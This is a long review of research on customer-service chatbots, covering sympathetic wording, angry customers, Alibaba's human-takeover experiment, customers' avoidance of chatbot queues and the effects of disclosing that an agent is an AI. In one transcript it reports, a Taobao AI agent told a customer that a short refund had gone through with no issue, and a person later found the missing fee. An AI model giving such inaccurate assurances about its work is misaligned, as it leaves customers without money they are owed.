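The researchers had made up the values of the bars, so the panel did not really explain the reply. The same bars also appeared beside the plain reply. One item on the authenticity questionnaire asked whether the reply reflected the AI's "true feelings", so people became more likely to agree with a claim after seeing a panel that gave no evidence for it. The researchers nevertheless suggest that smaller companies could use a similar panel without basing it on a real reading of the model. Such a company would be misleading customers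 about the software to make the software's sympathy acceptable.

### Studies that find a benefit

Rohden and Espartel (2026), in *Emotional artificial intelligence*, found that friendlier wording raised satisfaction in all three of their experiments. Participants, recruited mainly through social media, read a short exchange with a chatbot, imagined being the customer, and rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale.

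| Request | Participants | Example of friendlier wording | Satisfaction, plain | Satisfaction, friendlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a parcel | 108 | "I hope to help you find your package." | 3.44 | 3.97 |
| Booking a restaurant | 185 | "I believe this will be the ideal atmosphere for a celebration." | 4.05 | 4.35 |
| Booking a hotel | 286 | "I believe the suite is a great choice to celebrate this moment." | 3.69 | 3.99 |

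Participants who saw the friendlier wording were also more willing to recommend the service. In the two booking experiments, they rated the chatbot as much warmer and slightly more competent, and higher ratings of both warmth and competence were associated with higher satisfaction.

There is also a hint of the opposing processes from *Bots with Feelings* in the restaurant experiment. The friendlier wording was associated with a gain of about 0.76 points in satisfaction through perceived warmth. Among people who found the chatbot equally warm, however, those who had read the friendlier wording were 0.46 points less satisfied. The overall rise of 0.3 is the difference between the two. In the hotel experiment, the negative part was smaller and not statistically significant. These calculations are weaker evidence than the overall effects because the researchers randomly assigned the wording but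 not the impression of warmth.

None of these customers had a complaint, and the friendlier chatbot did little more than make pleasant remarks. In the hotel experiment, it also referred to the wedding anniversary that the customer had mentioned. Participants may have favored it for responding to this detail, which a chatbot can do without expressing any feeling.

*Empathic chatbots* (Juquelier, Poncin and Hazée, 2025) also found benefits across three experiments, in which empathetic chatbots made people more satisfied by giving them a stronger sense of dealing with someone and a better opinion of the information they received. But empathy could make the experience worse for customers who felt short of time. This fits the results for exchange-oriented customers, since someone in a hurry mostly wants the answer and has to read past the sympathy to reach it.

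Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When customers know it's AI*, collected 18 complaints about food deliveries, with the replies that merchants had posted, and had a language model write a second reply to each. They asked 180 people in China and the United Kingdom to rate replies without telling them who had written each one. Participants were satisfied with the apology in 66% of cases when the AI wrote the reply and 55% when a merchant did. For interactional justice, which covers courtesy, respect and empathy, the figures were 70% and 59%.

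The merchants' replies were easy to improve on. When a customer complained that the sashimi was old, the merchant denied the problem, while the AI apologised and offered a refund and a free meal. When a customer vomited after eating, the merchant pointed to a hotline, while the AI offered an investigation, a refund and medical compensation. Hao and colleagues had instructed the AI to consider both apology and compensation, and it did not have to pay for what it promised. Participants' satisfaction with the compensation differed by 12 percentage points between the two sets of replies, about as much as their satisfaction with the apology. The comparison therefore can't show that the AI's sympathetic wording made participants more satisfied.

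Participants rated each reply again after learning who had written it. Ratings of the AI's replies changed significantly on only one of eight measures, and ratings of the merchants' replies changed on four. Hao and colleagues conclude that people react negatively to humanlike language from an AI in emotionally charged complaints, especially once they know its source. But their before-and-after tests combine charged complaints with routine ones, so they don't show this.

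*Why Consumers Prefer Chatbots' Simulated Empathy* (2026) describes four experiments in which 1,435 people imagined telling a chatbot or a person about good or bad events at work, in education or in a lottery. They preferred simulated empathy from a chatbot to false empathy from a person, because they expected less feeling from a chatbot.

This fits poorly with the theory of expectation violation, since the belief that machines don't feel here made people more tolerant of a machine that pretended to. The two findings can still both be right, because people expect a person to feel the sympathy they express but don't expect this of a chatbot. However, the preference for a chatbot over an insincere person does not show whether a company's chatbot should use sympathetic or plain wording.

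### Why the results conflict

Labelling the agent as AI explains little of the disagreement between these studies, although it can affect how much empathy people see in a reply. Participants knew they were dealing with a chatbot in *Bots with Feelings*, where cheerful wording made no difference on average, and in Rohden and Espartel's experiments, where friendlier wording helped. The Chinese screenshots, where sympathy did harm, came from a channel called AI Customer Service.

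Imagined conversations don't reliably favour emotional wording, since the Chinese participants also only looked at screenshots and they reacted badly to sympathy. The use of imagined conversations could still have made the benefits in Rohden and Espartel's experiments look larger than they would be in real service, because a survey participant is barely inconvenienced by an extra sentence, while a customer waiting for a refund may resent it.

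Culture is harder to rule out because these researchers did not compare how customers in different countries responded to the same wording. Friendlier wording helped Portuguese participants with an imagined parcel, and sympathetic wording did harm in China, but the situations and the words also differed. Hao and colleagues recruited participants in two countries but combined the two groups in their main comparisons. Results can also conflict without any cultural difference, since the same cheerful chatbot helped some of the 88 participants in the textbook experiment and annoyed others.

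The distinction between routine and failed service fits the findings better. In Rohden and Espartel's research, customers had ordinary requests and liked the friendlier chatbot. The Chinese experiments involved an order that had not arrived, and the University of South Florida describes its findings as most relevant to sensitive cases where a company is trying to put things right. A customer whose parcel is missing may suspect that the company is offering sympathy instead of delivering it, while a customer whose request is going well has little reason to object to a pleasant remark.

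There are exceptions. Rohden and Espartel cite research in which empathetic chatbots reduced anger after a failure. Exchange-oriented customers disliked cheerfulness even in a routine return. The routine experiments also mostly used friendly or cheerful remarks, while the experiments on failures used sympathy about negative feelings, so the wording could explain the apparent effect of the situation.

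Another possibility is that customers accept an AI agent that acknowledges a feeling but object when it claims to share one. Kadambi and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They found that cognitive empathy raised trust slightly but affective empathy did not.

But avoiding claims of shared feeling may not be enough to prevent harm. The empathetic reply in the Chinese experiments mainly acknowledged the customer's feelings, and people still responded badly. According to the University of South Florida, customers objected to a machine recognising their emotions at all. However, its chatbots both acknowledged and mirrored feelings, so the two effects are hard to separate. A clearer test would give customers facing the same parcel delay either the facts alone, the facts with an acknowledgement of their frustration, or the facts with a claim to share it. Repeating the test with a parcel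 that arrived early, and "I'm delighted too" as the claim, would help separate the effect of the wording from that of the delay.

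## Angry customers, failed service and transfer to a person

Customers who are already angry when a conversation begins may react badly to a humanlike agent even before it offers any sympathy. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) attribute this to expectation violation. When a humanlike agent is less helpful than its manner led customers to expect, angry customers are more likely than others to blame it and to judge the company less favorably.

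### A chatbot called Jamie

Crolic and colleagues ran experiments with two versions of a simulated chat, one from "the Automated Customer Service Center" and one from "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a face and referred to itself as "I". In the first experiment, 197 people imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken and that a replacement would come too late. To make half of them angry, the researchers also had them imagine a delayed delivery, a long time on hold and several transfers between representatives. The chat did not resolve the problem and ended with a promise that someone would be in touch.

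Angry participants gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five and the plain chatbot 2.58. Participants who had read the calmer story rated Jamie slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a companion study, the researchers made people sad instead of angry, and these participants clearly preferred Jamie (2.53 against 1.90). The harm therefore seems specific to anger, which makes people more likely to hold someone responsible.

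Later experiments with angry participants measured what they thought of the company and whether they would buy from it.

| Situation (angry participants only) | Outcome | Plain chatbot | Jamie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem left open | Satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Problem left open | Opinion of the company, out of 7 | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Problem left open | Intention to buy, out of 7 | 3.57 | 2.73 |
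| Problem left open, no warning | Opinion of the company, out of 7 | 4.63 | 3.90 |
| Problem left open, warning about limits | Opinion of the company, out of 7 | 4.25 | 4.32 |

The experiment on buying also tested the explanation. Before the chat, participants expected more help from Jamie than from the plain chatbot (5.50 against 4.94 on a seven-point scale). Afterwards they rated the help from each about equally, so Jamie had disappointed them more. Calm participants were disappointed too, but they did not become less willing to buy. However, a formal test did not show that expectations affected angry participants' intentions more than calm participants', so this part of the explanation is weakly supported.

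The experiment with the warning is better evidence, since it changed expectations directly. Some participants read beforehand that the chatbot would do its best but was "just a bot", and that they shouldn't get their hopes too high. With that warning, Jamie did not harm the company's reputation. But the average was highest for the plain chatbot with no warning. A company that wants to please angry customers would therefore do better to leave Jamie out than to add Jamie and warn customers about its limits.

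Solving the problem also seemed to remove the harm. When the chat answered both of the customer's questions, angry participants thought equally well of the company whichever chatbot they had used. However, the test of whether solving the problem changed Jamie's effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

Crolic and colleagues also looked for the pattern in 461,689 chats between real customers and a European mobile phone company's chatbot in 2016 and 2017. Every customer saw the chatbot as the same cartoon woman, with a page about her likes and dislikes, so the researchers could not compare her with a plain version. Instead, they counted how often customers used angry words and how often they typed the chatbot's name, which they took as a sign of treating it like a person. Typing the name was associated with lower ratings among customers who used angry words, but made no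 detectable difference among those who used none.

This part of the study is much weaker than the experiments. Only 7.5% of the chats had a rating, and customers typed the chatbot's name only about three times per hundred chats. An angry customer who types the name may be scolding the chatbot rather than thinking of it as human.

These chatbots were crude by current standards, and Crolic and colleagues expected the effect to fade once chatbots performed as well as their humanlike manner led customers to expect. Today's AI agents disappoint customers less often, but when one fails an angry customer, a friendly name could still make the failure feel worse.

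### When the agent itself fails

Jamie's customers were angry before they met it. In other cases the agent causes the anger, and here the findings conflict.

*Don't shoot the messenger* (Jones, Neuman and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers have a worse experience when a humanlike chatbot is involved in a process failure, meaning a fault in how the company delivers the service. *AI Chatbots*, a conference paper on online shopping, distinguishes process failures from outcome failures. When the chatbot gave an inappropriate response, which is a process failure, customers were more aggressive towards a very humanlike chatbot than towards a less humanlike one. When a payment failed, which is an outcome failure, they were about equally aggressive towards both. This makes sense if a human manner mainly raises expectations about conversation. Customers would then expect a humanlike chatbot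 to understand a question about a late parcel, and would be angrier if it replied with advice on customs forms, but its manner would make little difference to their anger about a lost parcel.

Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues (2025), in *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, found the opposite. Customers were more likely to avoid a brand after a failure by a less humanlike chatbot, and the researchers recommend using more humanlike ones. Avoiding a brand is different from being rude to its chatbot, so both results could be true, but nobody has shown that this explains the disagreement. Crolic and colleagues' finding about customers who arrive angry has better support than any general rule about failures that the chatbot causes.

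Septianto reports that after a service failure, people felt more relief with a text chatbot than with a voicebot, and that those who felt more relief judged the service more favourably. Septianto found this advantage only in some situations. A plausible explanation is that typing, which is slower than speaking, gives people time to calm down, but text and voice differ in many other ways.

A humanlike voice can still be better than a mechanical one. Rutsatz (2026), in *It's not just what is said, but how it is said*, describes research at the University of Augsburg in which a more human voice made customers feel better supported after a service robot's mistake. This doesn't contradict Septianto's research, which compared voice with text rather than one voice with another. A company could offer text first to someone with a complaint and still use a natural voice for customers who phone.

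### Alibaba's experiment

The best evidence on what happens when an AI agent gets into difficulty comes from Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese online marketplace. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed an August 2024 experiment there with 647 human representatives and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of them to supervise an agent built on a large language model. The agent handled standard requests, and the representatives took over when necessary and handled all their other chats themselves. The other 345 representatives worked without the agent. The researchers compared how the two groups' results changed after Alibaba introduced the agent.

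For the standard requests, the AI agent lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The average rating across all chats in the study was 3.57, so this is a substantial drop. Chats became about 15% shorter. (Wang and colleagues give 16.8%, but they read percentages straight off a logarithmic scale, which overstates falls and understates rises. The percentages here and in the table below are converted.)

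Repeat contact within seven days, already common at 43% of all chats, rose by 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The agent therefore made little difference to whether customers had to come back, but it may have made this slightly more likely.

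Standard requests were only 5.8% of all chats, and the average rating across all chats did not fall, so a manager who looked only at that average would have missed the damage.

The researchers then sorted the agent's chats by whether and why a person took over. They matched each chat with a similar one that a representative in the other group had handled from start to finish. They based the matches on the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and other factors.

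| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Representative chose to step in | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (not significant at the 5% level) | −0.52 |
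| No transfer | 35.0% | −48% | No significant change | −0.86 |

Transfers worked well when the agent had simply reached the limit of what it could do. Customers took longer to get an answer, but they rated the service as highly as customers who had dealt with a person throughout.

Transfers after the customer had become frustrated went much worse, but the drop of 0.93 probably exaggerates the harm done by the agent and the late transfer. The researchers put a chat in this group because the customer became upset, whereas the matched customers started in a similar mood but may never have become upset. Some of the frustrated customers would have been hard to please whoever served them.

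Customers who never reached a person also gave much lower ratings, and no such explanation applies to them. The agent succeeded in these chats, since it finished them alone and the customers were no more likely to come back. There were so many of these chats that they account for roughly two-thirds of the overall drop in ratings. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked the agent's style of communication. Customers may also have felt rushed, because the chats were about half as long, or disliked being served by software at all. The experiment did not vary the agent's tone, so it can't separate these explanations.

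### What the representatives did after taking over

In one of the transcripts, a transfer to a person solved a problem that the AI agent had dismissed. A customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The agent said it was "deeply sorry" but did not look for the missing money, and told the customer that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. A representative took over, checked the order, found a service fee that the refund had left out and refunded the rest. The customer thanked them.

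Representatives tended to investigate less when they took over from the agent because a customer was frustrated than when they took over for a technical reason. They sent 8.9 messages on average after a frustrated customer's transfer, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. A language model, whose grades agreed closely with those of trained human readers, classed 44% of representatives as proactive after a frustrated customer's transfer and about 57% after a technical one. Representatives helping frustrated customers also scored lower on asking for information and offering solutions, but just as high on empathy.

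Wang and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, the tendency to stop trying when effort seems pointless. A representative who takes over an angry customer late in a chat may conclude that nothing will help. Pay may also have contributed. Alibaba paid representatives by the chat, with a bonus for quality on the requests they handled alone, but Wang and colleagues mention only payment by volume for standard requests. If the bonus did not apply to those, representatives had little financial reason to spend longer on an unhappy customer. But the same would have been true of technical transfers, so pay alone can't explain the difference.

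The researchers mainly attribute the better results of some transfers to timing. The software usually detected frustration late in the chat, after the customer's mood had worsened, but detected technical problems much earlier. Representatives who chose to step in also did so early, and they put in about as much effort as after technical transfers. But the researchers did not randomize the timing. Representatives may have stepped in early where they could see an easy solution, which would make early transfers look more effective than they are.

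A company could improve the timing by having some representatives only watch the agent's chats. They might notice trouble sooner, but they would spend their days dealing with customers the software had already annoyed. Under Alibaba's mixed arrangement, representatives who supervised the agent unexpectedly switched away less often from their own customers, and those customers' ratings rose by 0.09 points.

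### AI that helps the representative

AI can also suggest replies to a human representative instead of talking to the customer directly. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 representatives and more than 250,000 conversations. Representatives who received suggestions answered 22% faster and sent more messages. Their messages scored higher for information, solutions and empathy, with the largest improvement in empathy. New representatives gained far more than experienced ones.

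The suggestions helped noticeably when customers wanted to cancel a subscription, because representatives could find out why and offer an alternative. They barely improved the mood of customers who were complaining about the same problem again. Many of these complaints came from faults in the company's operations, such as repeated delivery failures, which representatives could explain more kindly with the suggestions but could not fix.

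Zhang and Narayandas also found that when a chatbot failed and transferred a customer to a representative, a very quick reply made the customer suspect that they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies improved customers' mood, so companies shouldn't assume that the fastest reply is best after such a transfer. But these customers probably want evidence that they have reached a person more than they want a pause. A reply that refers to the details of their case might provide that evidence without making them wait, though the experiment did not test this.

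Speed of reply is also different from speed of transfer, because a customer can reach a representative early in the conversation and still get answers at an ordinary human pace.

### Why customers avoid the chatbot at the front of the queue

Many customers try to avoid the AI agent. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people about a recent customer-service experience. More than three-quarters of those who used a chatbot waited less than a minute, compared with a third or fewer of those who dealt with a person. But chatbots resolved only 34% to 42% of requests, while people resolved 79% to 87%.

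Suppose customers wait ten minutes for a representative and then talk for five. A chatbot takes two minutes and resolves 40% of requests, and the remaining customers then join the queue. Starting with the chatbot takes 11 minutes on average (2 + 0.6 × 15), compared with 15 for going straight to a person. But six in ten customers spend 17 minutes and have to explain their problem twice.

In experiments, Kagan and colleagues gave people choices of this kind, with their own waiting time at stake. People chose the chatbot less often than they would have if they had only wanted to save time on average. The pattern held even when the researchers removed all mention of chatbots and people, and described only two routes with different steps. The researchers call this gatekeeper aversion, a combination of disliking uncertain waits and disliking being passed from one stage to another.

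Distrust of software mattered less than the risk of a second wait. When the two routes worked identically and only the labels differed, people showed no detectable preference for the human one. But when waits were long, people avoided a first stage labelled as a chatbot more than the two-stage process alone would explain. These results suggest that a warmer chatbot personality would not address the main objection, since the customer would still risk a second wait.

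Kagan and colleagues tested changes to the process. People were more willing to try the chatbot when they were told the average total time for each route. They were also more willing when the chatbot told them it couldn't handle a request instead of always proposing an answer, but only if waits were short. People also chose the chatbot more often when a failed attempt shortened their wait for a person. In the example above, a company could hold the customer's place in the queue while they talk to the chatbot. The worst case would then be 15 minutes, the same as going straight to a person.

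### Choosing between a plainer tone and a faster transfer

A company has good reason to drop the name, the face and the chatty "I" when customers are likely to be angry. Crolic and colleagues suggest detecting anger early in the conversation, or using plain chatbots for complaints and humanlike ones elsewhere. The second option looks more practical, because customers form their expectations before the agent has done anything. If an agent called Maya becomes "Automated Service" halfway through an argument, the customer will already have those expectations and may find the change odd. A retailer often knows beforehand who is likely to be angry, because its records show which parcels are late and it can see who clicks "Make a complaint".

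Plain wording can still be courteous and state the agent's limits precisely. "This service can track your parcel and refund the delivery charge, but it can't change a customs decision" is more useful than a general warning not to hope for much. A customer with a customs dispute will know to ask for a person at once, and customers who want a refund won't be discouraged.

Whether a transfer helps more than sympathy depends on who can solve the problem. If the agent can refund the charge, it should do so immediately, since angry participants had no complaint about Jamie once their questions were answered. If only a representative can approve the refund, another sympathetic message delays the transfer and may provoke reactance in customers who dislike software commenting on their feelings. If the same depot has lost three parcels in a month, neither the agent nor the representative can do much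 until someone corrects how the depot handles parcels.

Companies could also base transfers on events instead of mood, such as two failed attempts to find an order or a refund above the agent's limit. These events are visible at once, whereas Alibaba's software usually recognised frustration only after it had built up. Nobody has yet tested such a rule against a frustration detector with real customers. A large company could run this experiment fairly easily, provided it counted repeat contacts as well as ratings and gave representatives the same pay and case history under both rules.

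## What happens when customers are told they are talking to an AI

A customer who believes that Maya is a person has no reason to ask for a human agent. Telling customers that they are dealing with an AI, known as disclosure, prevents this misunderstanding, but many companies fear that it also drives customers away. The best-known experiment on the question seems to confirm this fear, although it tested something quite different from customer service.

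### The sales call that lost four-fifths of its buyers

*Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with a financial services company in Asia that was offering customers a promotion on renewing a loan. The researchers randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from either a human worker or a voice chatbot. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient workers and far better than inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

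This is a relative fall. If 100 in every 1,000 customers bought when they weren't told the chatbot was an AI, about 20 in every 1,000 would buy when they were told.

Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and spent much less time on the call. Temple University's *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020) adds that they had no problem being rude to it. They also thought it was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as capable as the chatbot that did not disclose it was an AI. Luo and colleagues conclude that customers were reacting to the idea of a machine rather than its performance.

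The experiment does not show how much disclosure would hurt a customer-service department today. The company called customers who had not asked for anything and lost little by hanging up. A customer who contacts the company about a missing parcel still has that problem after closing the chat. An automated sales call also suggests that the company is calling thousands of people at almost no cost, which is a fair reason to pay it less attention. An AI agent's reply to a customer's own message does not suggest this.

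Customers have also changed since the experiment. Few people had spoken to a capable voice chatbot before 2019, and Luo and colleagues found that disclosure did less harm among customers who already had experience with AI. Many more customers have that experience now, but some may have learned to distrust chatbots, so we can't assume that the effect has shrunk. Still, companies have no good evidence that they would lose four-fifths of their service customers by telling them they are talking to an AI.

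### Disclosure combined with humanlike speech

A later experiment, reported in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, tested whether a more humanlike voice could offset the negative effect of disclosure. Xu, Dai and Yan worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads, and randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to receive calls from different versions of its voice chatbot. The chatbot asked whether the driver still ran a certain route and offered a load. Some versions used interjections such as "well" and "super", some used fillers such as "that, uh", and some used both.

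Xu and colleagues' online appendix gives the results for all six versions. The table compares each one, in percentage points, with the plain chatbot that did not identify itself.

| Speech | Response, no disclosure | Response, disclosure | Intention to accept, no disclosure | Intention to accept, disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Baseline | −11.1 | Baseline | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | Not tested | +10.1 | Not tested |
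| Fillers | +7.3 | Not tested | +19.7 | Not tested |
| Both | +7.3 | +1.8 (not significant) | +13.3 | +15.0 |

About 85% of drivers responded to the plain chatbot, and about 35% showed an intention to accept the load. The disclosure reduced responses from about 85% to 74%, a relative fall of 13%. The study's summary also reports that humanlike speech made conversations at least 24.9% longer. Interjections alone had no significant effect on length.

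*Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an account from Xu's business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler, reports that humanlike speech helped about equally with or without disclosure. This is true of drivers' intention to accept a load but not of their willingness to respond. Among drivers who heard both interjections and fillers, the response rate was still about 5.5 percentage points lower when the chatbot identified itself. Humanlike speech roughly halved the drop in response rate from disclosure, and it raised responses overall by enough to make up for the rest.

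More surprisingly, disclosing that the plain chatbot was an AI made drivers less likely to respond but did not reduce the share who showed an intention to accept the load. Perhaps most of the drivers who hung up on hearing that the caller was an AI would have refused the load anyway. If so, disclosure lost the company little business. However, an intention to accept did not guarantee a completed job, because the chatbot left the price for someone else to discuss later.

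Some drivers may also have missed the disclosure. In the sample recordings, the chatbot introduces itself as YunYou's AI customer service, then in its next turn calls itself "the dispatcher", a job title that suggests a person. The experiment measured what drivers did, so it doesn't show how many understood that they were talking to software.

Xu and colleagues suggest that humanlike speech worked by increasing trust, since drivers told the more humanlike chatbot more about themselves. This evidence is indirect, because drivers also have more chances to talk about themselves in longer conversations. After the platform adopted the humanlike speech, the response rate rose by 6.8 percentage points among 572 drivers who were called both before and after the change. That comparison had no control group, so other changes on the platform could have contributed.

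These drivers were more like service customers than the people who received loan calls were, because the chatbot was offering them work they might want. But the platform still initiated the calls. A driver can ignore a call and wait for another load, whereas a customer who abandons a complaint usually gives up the refund.

### Whether customers notice

A disclosure can affect customers only if they notice it, and many do not. *Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots* (Van der Goot, Koubayová and van Reijmersdal, 2024) reports an online experiment run in June 2021 with 194 people, most of them in the United States. Participants complained about an order to a food delivery company's chatbot, which introduced itself to one group as "Sara" and to the other as "Sara, a chatbot".

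The disclosure had no significant effect on how humanlike Sara seemed or on participants' sense of dealing with a social being. About 27% of those who saw no disclosure thought Sara was human, compared with 14% of those who saw it, but this difference was not significant either.

Participants later had to pick out Sara's opening message, and only 24% of those who had seen the disclosure chose correctly. More than half chose the version without the word "chatbot". Because most of these participants did not remember the disclosure, the experiment can't show that customers don't mind dealing with an AI. It was also too small to detect anything less than a moderate effect, and it did not measure trust or satisfaction.

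Among participants who did not get the disclosure, 67% still said they had been dealing with something nonhuman. In eight interviews before the experiment, people mentioned Sara's fast replies, perfect grammar and requests to rephrase. Today's AI agents ask customers to rephrase less often, so customers have fewer clues and depend more on the company to tell them they are talking to an AI.

Interviewees who noticed the disclosure found it useful. One said it saved effort, because there was no need to be polite or write complicated sentences. Some thought Sara's apologies were less sincere once they knew the conversation was scripted. But they cared most about the immediate refund, and one said, "She still helped me, even though it's a machine."

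Customers can miss a disclosure because of where or how it is made. Twilio's *Your customers don't hate AI*, a blog post by a company that sells customer-communications software, describes disclosures that appear in a website's chat window but not in text messages. Sometimes a voice agent identifies itself only once, quickly, before the caller has settled into the call. Some companies rely on the word "agent" in a name as the disclosure, but many customers would take it to mean a person.

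### When to say it, and how

*The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents* reports three experiments in which nearly all participants noticed the disclosure. De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues (2025) had people order from a fictitious fast-food delivery service through a working chatbot, mostly by pressing buttons. In the first experiment, with 160 people, the only difference was whether the chatbot's greeting included the words "I am a chatbot". Those words lowered trust in the company from 5.26 to 4.81 on a seven-point scale and people's opinion of it by a full point.

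Intention to buy barely changed (5.17 without the disclosure and 5.06 with it), and the difference was not statistically significant. De Cicco and colleagues nevertheless describe a negative effect on purchases, because people who trusted the company less also intended to buy less. Disclosure might reduce sales by lowering trust, but the experiment detected no overall reduction in intention to buy.

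The second experiment, with 231 people, added a more sociable version of the chatbot, which used the customer's name, informal wording, emojis and animated pictures.

| Chatbot's manner | Trust without disclosure | Trust with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.35 | 4.23 |
| Sociable | 5.03 | 5.23 |

Disclosure lowered trust by more than a point when the chatbot was plain, but had no significant effect when it was sociable. This resembles the result with the truck drivers, and here we know that participants noticed the disclosure. But every order went smoothly, and sympathetic wording can annoy customers after a failure, so the result doesn't show that emojis would make disclosure easier to accept for someone whose parcel is missing.

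The third experiment, with 214 people, varied the timing of the disclosure. One group read on a separate page before the chat that they were about to interact with a chatbot supported by artificial intelligence. Their trust averaged 5.25, almost the same as without disclosure (5.26). Another group learned this during the chat, and their trust averaged 3.82. Their intention to buy was also lower, at 3.94 compared with 5.42 for those who saw the page first.

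De Cicco and colleagues attribute the difference to "speciesism", meaning a belief that humans are superior to machines. They think a reminder mid-conversation brings this prejudice to mind, whereas an earlier notice does not. Only people who scored high on their speciesism scale lost trust. However, the scale includes statements about preferring to deal with humans, so it may partly measure an ordinary dislike of chatbots.

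The wording could also explain much of the gap. The chatbot that identified itself during the chat called itself "a programmed textbot" and later thanked customers for ordering with "the chatbot Pizzabot". The separate page carried one neutral statement. Testing timing alone would have required showing both groups the same sentence the same number of times.

Disclosure "before the conversation" meant different things in this study and in that of Luo and colleagues, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Luo and colleagues found that disclosure did the most harm before the conversation and less when it came late. Their borrowers answered an unexpected call and heard at once that the caller was a machine, while the people ordering food had chosen to open a chat and read a notice before it began.

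In the loan experiment, some customers learned that the caller was a chatbot only after the sales conversation, and others only after making their decision. Disclosure after the decision can't put customers off buying, but it also comes too late to help them decide.

When customers contact an AI agent themselves, the most promising option these studies tested is a short, neutral statement before the first exchange. De Cicco and colleagues compare it to a cookie notice, which people often accept automatically, so some customers would probably miss it. A label that stays on the screen might solve that problem without interrupting the conversation, but none of these experiments tested one.

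### Disclosure when the agent makes a mistake

Customers who know they are dealing with an AI may judge its mistakes differently. Texas A&M's *Research finds hotel booking chatbots can ‘creep out’ customers* describes a survey of 340 adults in the United Kingdom who had used chatbots to book hotels. The researchers looked at what made people uneasy, including inaccurate answers and signs that the chatbot was deceptive.

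Disclosure made people more sensitive to possible deception but less disturbed by inaccurate answers, which they were more likely to attribute to the limits of AI than to dishonesty. For example, a hotel guest who is quoted the wrong room rate may suspect a trick if they believe a person quoted it, but assume a software error if they know it came from an AI assistant.

Texas A&M calls disclosure a "simple fix", but a survey can't show that disclosure itself reduces unease. People who remember a chatbot identifying itself may have used different hotels or had different experiences from those who don't. Inaccuracy was by far the strongest source of unease, so a hotel would probably help customers more by making sure its chatbot gives correct room rates than by changing its greeting.

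In experiments reviewed by van der Goot and colleagues, customers whose problem a chatbot could not deal with trusted it more if they knew it was a chatbot. Lower expectations probably explain part of this, as they did when a warning that Jamie was "just a bot" prevented its failure from harming the company's reputation. When the chatbot did not fail, disclosure reduced trust if the service mattered a great deal to customers and had no effect if it mattered less.

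A company can't disclose only in the conversations that will go wrong, because it can't predict which ones will. But it does know how often its AI agent fails at each kind of request. A company whose agent often misunderstands customs disputes has more to gain from telling customers that the agent is an AI than one whose agent almost always gets refunds right, even though the second company might find disclosure easier to announce.

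Disclosure can also make customers wonder why the company is using an AI. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) summarises an experiment in which customers rated the service lower because they assumed that the company was using a chatbot to cut costs. Showing customers that the chatbot saves them time might address that objection, but giving it a friendlier voice would not.

### Telling customers about the people behind the chatbot

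Some companies face the reverse question of whether to tell customers that human representatives write some of their chatbot's messages. Gnewuch and colleagues call this combination of chatbot and humans a hybrid service agent, and studied one at a multinational telecommunications company in February 2019.

The chatbot always introduced itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot". If the software was less than 95% confident that it had understood a message, it passed the message to a representative, who could approve a suggested reply, edit it or write a new one. Representatives stepped in during 60.8% of chats. Before the experiment, the company did not tell customers that representatives were involved, so many people thought they were writing only to software when a representative was also reading their messages.

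The researchers randomly assigned 8,966 customers to four groups. The first group read at the start that a "human colleague" would answer if Lisa could not. The second was told that a person was involved only when a representative stepped in. The third received both notices. The fourth received neither, and saw a message that Lisa was "currently looking for an answer" while a person dealt with their question.

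| Notice about human involvement | Words per customer message | Replies by representatives, per chat | Representatives' time, per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 0.74 | 38 seconds |
| At the start | 8.8 | 1.03 | 53 seconds |
| When a person stepped in | 7.2 | 1.02 | 54 seconds |
| Both | 8.9 | 1.26 | 63 seconds |

Customers who knew from the start that a person might read their messages wrote longer and more natural sentences. A second experiment suggested that they did this to make a good impression. For example, someone might type "wrong bill" to a machine, but "I just received a bill and I think it contains a mistake" to a person. Longer messages were harder for the software to interpret, so it passed more of them to representatives.

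This explanation fits the notice at the start better than the later one. Customers who learned about the representative only when one stepped in wrote messages almost as long as those from customers who never learned, but representatives sent them nearly 40% more replies. Perhaps these customers asked further questions once they knew a person was there.

The extra work did not measurably improve results. Gnewuch and colleagues graded how fully each chat resolved the customer's problem and found no significant difference between the four versions. Customers who received the notice at the start were also slightly more negative in their messages and more likely to ask for a person, although very few in any group asked for one.

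The cost to a company today could be much smaller. This chatbot matched each message to a list of expected requests, which works best with short phrases. An AI agent built on a large language model can generally handle a full, polite sentence, so it would have less reason to pass one to a representative. The case for telling customers has not weakened in the same way. People ask software naive or embarrassing questions partly because they don't expect anyone to judge them. If they know a representative may be reading, they can decide what to leave out.

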